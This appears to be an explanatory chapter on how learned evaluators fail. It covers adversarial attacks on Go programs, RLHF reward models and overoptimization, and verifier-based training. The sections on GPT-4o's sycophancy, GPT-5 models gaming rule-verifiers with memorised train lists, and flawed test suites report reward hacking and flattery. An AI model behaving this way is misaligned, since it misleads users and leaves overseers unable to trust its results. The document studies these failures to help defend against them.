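In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 119 of 2,050 games against KataGo without search and none of 50 at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing power as it had already used. It then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits.

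Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new attackers against each.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

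The first two rows show results for KataGo's own approach of adding known attack positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack" against the December network. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating a board position. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper searches.

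The second defense was to train the attacker and KataGo alternately for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had trained against, but its defense did not carry over to the next one. The attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, variations that people find no harder to handle.

The third defense replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from all parts of the board in a single layer. It still lost to a cyclic attack, so convolution cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. This fits the part of Wu's explanation about scarce data.

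KataGo's developers released their own transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks play better and misread complicated fights less often. Even with better reading in ordinary games, they may still lose to a trained attacker, as Tseng and colleagues' transformer did.

Defending against a known attack takes little computing power, so Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. They also suggest training programs against a more varied population of opponents.

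### What more search repairs

A search can correct a bad evaluation if it reaches positions that the network judges correctly. The network's estimates improve near the capture of a ring, and at the end of the game the rules determine the true result. With more visits, the search is more likely to reach these positions while KataGo can still save the ring. Extra visits helped KataGo against every cyclic attack, and some attacks nearly stopped working. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Against the December 2023 network, the win rate of the attacker in the table fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*.

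Search was much less effective against the original attack. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. That match may slightly understate how much search helps, because KataGo ran 1,024 search threads at once, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits.

Even when a deeper search avoids a mistake, the error remains in the value network. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) reports a similar problem in a program that plays competitive Pokémon. Its value network stayed too optimistic early in the game, and deeper search hid this without correcting it.

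### Average strength and worst cases

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 by avoiding fights, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). He had a two-stone head start and five hours to play, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Most observers still expected him to lose, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Pelrine had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

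Ordinary matches would hardly reveal a weakness this rare. Suppose a large ring appears in one game in a thousand and the program loses every such game. Against an otherwise equal opponent, its score falls from 50% to 49.95%, a loss of about a third of an Elo point. That is less than the uncertainty of about one point in the 100,000-game tests that Stockfish's developers ran. But an attacker that can force a ring in almost every game would beat the program almost every time.

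Programs of similar strength can also differ greatly in how often they lose to opponents trained to beat them. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) presents a digital card game agent that won about half its games against the reigning champion program. Attackers trained against each program won 90% of games against the champion, which doesn't search, but only 62% against Rubin's agent, which does. The settings differed somewhat between the two tests, and the programs used different networks, so search may not explain the whole gap. When Rubin's agent searched over 64 guesses about the hidden cards instead of 16, the attacker's win rate rose to 69%.

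## Reward models learned from human comparisons

Chess and Go programs can learn from who won. A chatbot's answer has no such definite result to show whether it was helpful, so developers ask people to judge it. Grades are hard to compare, since one rater's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model fitted to many such choices can score any answer, including ones nobody has compared. Developers then train a language model to earn high scores from the reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

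### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody had a reward function. Their best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Anyone can recognize a backflip, but Christiano and colleagues saw no clear way to write a reward function that would produce one.

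OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes how a robot learned to do a backflip from human comparisons. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two short clips of its behavior and chose the one closer to a backflip. The program fitted a reward function to these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to collect more of that reward. The person then compared clips of the robot's new attempts, and the process repeated. After about 900 choices, made in less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright.

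The person supplied at most 900 bits of information about backflips, far fewer than the billions that can be needed under Marklund and colleagues' bound. That bound assumes no generalization, but a network that has learned from a few half-finished flips can score similar ones.

DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* reports that the method achieved superhuman results in some Atari games but failed completely in two others, Qbert and Breakout. This early system was also susceptible to reward hacking.

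### Turning choices into scores

A reward model for text is usually a language model with an extra output that returns a single number. To connect that number to people's choices, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ to two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

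This is the maximum entropy formula for human driving, applied to a choice between two options. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the model scores one answer 1.2 and another 0.2. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of 2 points between the scores would raise the chance to 88%, and a gap of 3 points to 95%.

Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of

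$$\text{loss} = \ln\bigl(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\bigr)$$

over all the recorded choices. If the rater did prefer the first answer, the loss is 0.31. If the rater preferred the second, it is 1.31. Either way, training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, with a force proportional to the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater didn't make. That is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so surprising choices change the model more.

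Only differences between scores affect the loss, so a score of 1.2 means little on its own. The size of a gap shows how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much better it is. If 95% of raters prefer one answer, the gap is 3 points, whether they rejected the other for a spelling mistake or because it would have poisoned the user.

Raters typically agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would fail to predict many individual choices.

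### Picking the best answer or training toward it

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This is the simplest form of planning, with the language model as the planner and the reward model as the evaluator. It needs no world model, because the reward model scores the text itself.

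Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the model's behavior before this training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. If the new policy always gives an answer that the old one gave one time in 100, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

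The policy that solves this problem exactly has the form

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}$$

which is the Boltzmann optimizer that Cross and colleagues analyzed, with power $1/\lambda$. Suppose the starting policy gives the 0.2-point carpet answer 90% of the time and the 1.2-point answer 10% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the better-scoring answer rises to 23%. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it rises to 45%, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ to more than 99.9%. A weak penalty therefore lets the reward model decide almost everything.

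Best-of-n also moves the distribution of answers away from the starting policy. The standard formula for this divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how answer quality changes as optimization against a reward model continues. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

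The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the distance at which the gold score peaks:

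$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The peak scores are $\alpha^2/4\beta$ and $\beta d^*_{\text{RL}}$. For an illustration of best-of-n with made-up coefficients, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

| Answers compared | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
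| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With this proxy, picking from 60,000 answers would be hardly better than picking from 4. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization, with $\beta$ falling smoothly as proxy size increased. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the size of the language model itself from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters left the gold score's peak at almost the same distance. The widely used KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance and had an effect similar to stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

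Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. With independent, normally distributed noise, as in the counterexample that Yudkowsky accepts, each extra proxy point still brings a fixed fraction of a gold point:

$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that differ from those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

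Collecting fresh comparisons during training should reduce this problem. If developers split the same total distance into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts a gain of $\beta d \ln k$. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

Later work found similar curves for methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

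Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They proved that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, a thousand comparisons cap the gain at 3.9 standard deviations, and a million raise the cap only to 5.4. With a thousand comparisons, a divergence above 7.6 can't raise the cap at all, and it risks over-optimization.

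Aouad and colleagues tested this using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their predicted square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward for the smallest proxy, against 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fit that proxy almost equally well, at 99.0%, but the predicted curve did significantly better for larger proxies trained on noiseless labels. Like the first theorem of Marklund and colleagues, the theory assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a new policy.

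### Low test error and large regret

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to very bad behavior. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) worked out when this can happen. They measure a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward on the training distribution $D$, divided by the range of the true reward. They scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a distribution safe, for a given error $\epsilon$ and regret $L$, if every reward model with error at most $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

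Their first result is encouraging. If $D$ gives every state and action some probability, then for any $L$ above 0 there is an error low enough to make $D$ safe. Fluri's summary of the paper on LessWrong gives a sufficient condition:

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}\,J}{\text{range}\,R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $R$ is the true reward and $J$ is the total discounted reward of a policy. The minimum makes the condition hard to meet. If the rarest action makes up one part in a billion of the data, the permitted error is at most of that order.

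The second result reverses the order and fixes $\epsilon$ in advance. If some policy has regret of at least $L$ and everything it does makes up less than a share $\epsilon$ of the data, then $D$ is unsafe, because a reward model could overrate exactly that behavior and still pass the test.

A chatbot that receives one dangerous request shows how this works. Fluri and colleagues use the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the numbers here are invented:

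| Answer | True reward | Share of data | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| Harmful instructions, ordinary text | 0 | 39.9% | 0 |
| Harmful instructions, emoji for spaces | 0 | 0.1% | 2 |

The reward model is wrong only about the third answer, the emoji answer, so its average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. A policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives that answer, and its regret is 1. An average error below 0.001 would have ruled this out, because the model would have to overrate the emoji answer by at least 1 point to score it as high as the refusal.

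Adding examples of the emoji style would fix this case, but there are many other styles. Suppose the developers accept an error of 1% and there are 100 harmful styles. Whatever data they collect, at least one style makes up no more than 1% of it. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that, for an accepted error of $\epsilon$, no training distribution is safe if there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies whose behavior doesn't overlap.

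Penalizing the trained policy for moving away from the starting policy makes this failure less likely but still possible. Suppose the starting policy refuses 90% of the time and uses the emoji style once in 10,000 answers. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, the trained policy gives the emoji answer 71% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, it does so only about 0.03% of the time. The reward model would then have to score the emoji answer above 10 to make it the most likely one, but because that answer is rare in the data, a score of 10.2 adds only about 0.01 to the average error. Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed penalty, training can still produce a worst-case policy if its behavior is rare enough in the data.

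These are worst-case results, like those of Cross and colleagues. In a summary, Fluri leaves open how much of the trouble with real chatbots comes from this source and calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Developers can try to detect unfamiliar answers by training several reward models on the same data, each from a different random start. Their scores should be similar where the data was plentiful and differ elsewhere. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and an unfamiliar one 5.0, 1.0 and 0.6. The unfamiliar answer has the higher average, 2.2 against 2.0. But if the planner uses the lowest score, or subtracts half the standard deviation from the average, the ordinary answer ranks higher.

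Researchers have tested such ensembles in Gao and colleagues' set-up, including a version in which a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement among raters. The ensembles reduced over-optimization and improved results both with and without the wrong labels. A 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concludes more cautiously that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models that learn from the same comparisons can share a mistake, in which case comparing their scores won't reveal it.

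*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also uses disagreement among raters. Its method gives a reward less weight when an ensemble of value networks disagrees or when human ratings vary widely. In small grid worlds, it cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine standard algorithms. But the raters were simulated, and the other tests used simulated robots, so the result is weak evidence about language models. The method also assumes that the reward's error is limited by how much the networks and raters disagree. That assumption fails when people consistently prefer something that is bad for them. For example, many people like to hear that they are right, and a reward model can learn this preference with high confidence.

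### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

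OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

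Adding a new signal to the reward can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user ratings have a weight of 20% and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The ranking switches when the weight of the user ratings passes one third, even though each signal's scores stay the same.

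Several checks before the release failed to stop it:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided on a release tracked sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Sycophancy was not among the problems they named, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

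OpenAI had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' unease. It went with the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on what users liked in the short term. A more accurate reward model would not have helped, since it would only have predicted users' thumbs ratings better. Gao and colleagues had noted that what raters choose can differ from what people actually want, a difference their gold model couldn't capture. Their example was a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

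OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment and includes no measurements of how much each change contributed, so the thumbs signal may have mattered less than it appears. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models with volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It planned to change training and system prompts to explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy.

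### Testing a reward model before using it

The most basic test, held-out agreement, measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, on pairs it didn't learn from. Public benchmarks apply the same idea to shared sets of answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The "ties" area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring red much higher than green. The best model at publication scored 84.1% overall but 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

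Malik and colleagues then tested how well the benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness. For best-of-16 sampling, the correlation between benchmark score and average performance on seven other tests was 0.87 across 113 reward models. The connection was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Among 17 reward models, low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some high scorers hardly helped at all because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

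One likely reason for the difference is that picking the best of 16 answers stays close to the starting policy, where answers resemble those in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning can move much further from that policy and find answers that no benchmark includes.

Other tests have also given mixed results:

- Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.
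- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Scores on an older multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the differences in results, while scores on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that resistance to reward hacking mattered more than the RewardBench score. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made answers longer and longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

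Papers that introduce a benchmark usually report that it predicts results better than older ones, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) does, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Accuracy predicts results imperfectly, partly because it counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) instead weights errors by the harm they do during training. This usually improves the correlation with the final result, though the correlation can still be weak.

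A reward model can also make the right choice for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. A language model trained with the first kept improving, but one trained with the second got much worse, even as its reward rose. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a reward model may rightly prefer a comforting reply to a cold one, but because the comforting reply has bullet points. Training on such a judgment can teach a language model to add bullet points instead of comfort. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, helped write the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them. It also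 got the best results when tested, so the measure may favor its style of reasoning.

A stricter test is to train a new agent from scratch with the finished reward model. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that this can fail in simple simulated tasks. A reward model that learns alongside one agent, as in the backflip experiment, may have scored only the kinds of mistakes that agent made.

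Agents that use tools are harder to judge than chatbots because the evaluator has to assess a long series of actions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built Plan-RewardBench from 1,171 pairs of such records, called trajectories. Each includes the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and what the tools returned. A panel of language models chose the better trajectory in each pair. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs, and they agreed well with each other. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50:

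| Evaluator | Average | Refusing unsafe requests | Hard plans over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (general language model) | 70.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 69.2 | 58.5 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5 (general language model) | 68.5 | 84.8 | 45.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 65.9 | 53.9 | 61.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 52.8 | 54.9 | 49.1 |

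The Skywork model had the top score on RewardBench 2, with 96.7% on safety, but here it did little better than chance at recognizing a good refusal. There are only 51 safety pairs, so each score on them could be off by 10 points or more, but the drop is far larger. Newer language models would probably do better than those in the table. Several evaluators also struggled with length, doing worse than guessing beyond about 32,000 tokens (word fragments).

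Some of the errors would be easy for an agent to exploit in training. Evaluators often gave credit for repeating a failed tool call unchanged, or for finishing the original plan after the user had changed the request. They also tended to score agents that made unnecessary tool calls higher than agents that simply answered the question, so training on these scores could teach an agent to make calls it doesn't need.

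## Rule-based and learned graders for reasoning models

For some tasks, a short program can score a model's answers, so developers don't need a reward model to predict what a rater would think. The program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. A program or model that checks whether an answer is correct and returns a score is called a verifier. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they use it heavily for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. For tasks that no program can check, developers use learned graders, often while training the same model.

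### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. A preliminary version, R1-Zero, learned only from rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a rule could check it against the correct answer. For programming problems, software ran the model's code against test cases. The format reward, which had the same weight as the accuracy reward, went to answers that kept the reasoning inside special tags. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

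The model answered each question 16 times, and the training algorithm compared the rewards $r_i$ within that group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, while the wrong ones earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so $A_i$ is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

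Comparing answers within a group also removes the need for a critic. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that the older algorithm PPO trains a critic, or value model, to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. This model adds computation because it is usually about as large as the language model itself. The prediction is also hard for reasoning models, because they often revise or contradict what they wrote earlier. On mathematics problems, PPO with its usual setting did considerably worse than the group method, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning.

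DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek still used learned rewards to train the final R1 model, because rules cannot determine whether a reply to a general question is helpful. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of replies. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the replies in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and matched the lengths of winning and losing replies across the dataset. It trained a safety model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for more steps could lead to reward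 hacking.

DeepSeek also added a hand-written reward for the share of words in the intended language, because R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese. This reward slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher said that almost all reinforcement learning on language models that year might have drawn on R1 in some way.

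### Passing a check without finding the rule

Written checks can fail too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and their cars, and told them which trains go east and which go west. The models had to write a general rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

The ordinary verifier applies the proposed rule to the listed trains and checks whether it gives the correct directions. A model can therefore pass by writing "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" without explaining the directions. To catch this, Helff and colleagues ran each answer through a second check that renames every train and car but keeps colors and other properties the same. A real rule still works with the new names, but a list of the old names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary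 check and failed the second one.

They tested models on 1,000 tasks, of which the hardest 250 produced most of the shortcuts:

| Model | Hard tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
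| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Across all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini took 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. More reasoning helped it find both real rules and shortcuts. Some answers disguised the list as a rule. In one, GPT-5 required that a train contain one of several cars identified by name.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, since none of the other models took any. The comparison between model families is weak evidence, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Olmo 3, an open model known to have had such training, also took no shortcuts, but Olmo 3.1, which had more of it, took 13.

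The controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, identically except for the verifier. In the copy trained on the ordinary check, the rewards from the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept climbing while the reward under renaming leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the copy trained on the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. The result covers one kind of puzzle and one small model, and it does not show whether the grade itself becomes the goal of a model trained this way.

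### Why rising reward can hide falling correctness

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training against a faulty verifier does harm. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of right answers is $p(1-q)$. Suppose training raises $p$ from 50% to 80% while $q$ rises from 20% to 60%. The average reward rises by 30 points, but the share of right answers falls from 40% to 32%.

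With dots for rates of change, correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift toward wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers overall. Moya and colleagues also derived when $q$ itself grows:

$$(\mathbf h - \mathbf g)\cdot(\mathbf g - \mathbf n) + q\,|\mathbf h - \mathbf g|^2 > 0$$

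Here $\mathbf g$, $\mathbf h$ and $\mathbf n$ are the directions of parameter change that make right answers, wrongly accepted answers and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The first term is positive if the changes that favor right answers over rejected ones also favor wrongly accepted answers over right ones. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so training pushes a model more strongly toward wrongly accepted answers if it already produces many of them.

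Developers can't reliably tell from the training record whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. The same verifier could return the same scores in two cases, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which a third are wrong. The prompts, answers, scores and gradients would then be statistically identical. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor limited to this record can tell the cases apart, and that no correction based on it can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking right ones. The theorem treats every standard of correctness that fits the verifier's scores as possible. A reviewer who understands the task can rule out many of these standards, but only with knowledge that the verifier didn't supply.

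The proposed remedy is to audit some accepted answers for correctness and add a correction to the training update that makes the wrong ones it finds less likely. Before applying this correction, the method removes any part of it that would slow the growth in acceptance.

The method was tested on a toy task in which a small language model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so a model could pass by copying the hint.

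| Training | Right answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | 97.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |

The model trained on the verifier alone passed the check 99.4% of the time. The task made this outcome easy to produce, since 30% of the examples used to prepare the model were already wrong answers that passed. In a simpler simulation, the result depended heavily on how many accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

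### Test suites that accept wrong code

The same problem exists in the test suites that developers use. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public programming benchmarks in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Earlier work had found that training tolerates random errors in up to 15% of scores with little loss, because they average out. Errors from a test suite that misses a bug don't average out, because the suite rewards the same wrong program every time.

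Zhang measured the effect in an experiment whose main hypotheses and analyses were preregistered. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark. In one version, the reward came from MBPP's original tests, about 3 per task. In the other, it came from a separate set of about 105 generated tests per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

On new tasks, the model trained with the better tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than the one trained with the original tests, and the upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points. The original tests overstated success during training by 8.37 points, but the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow. The untrained model already produced the same wrong programs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests.

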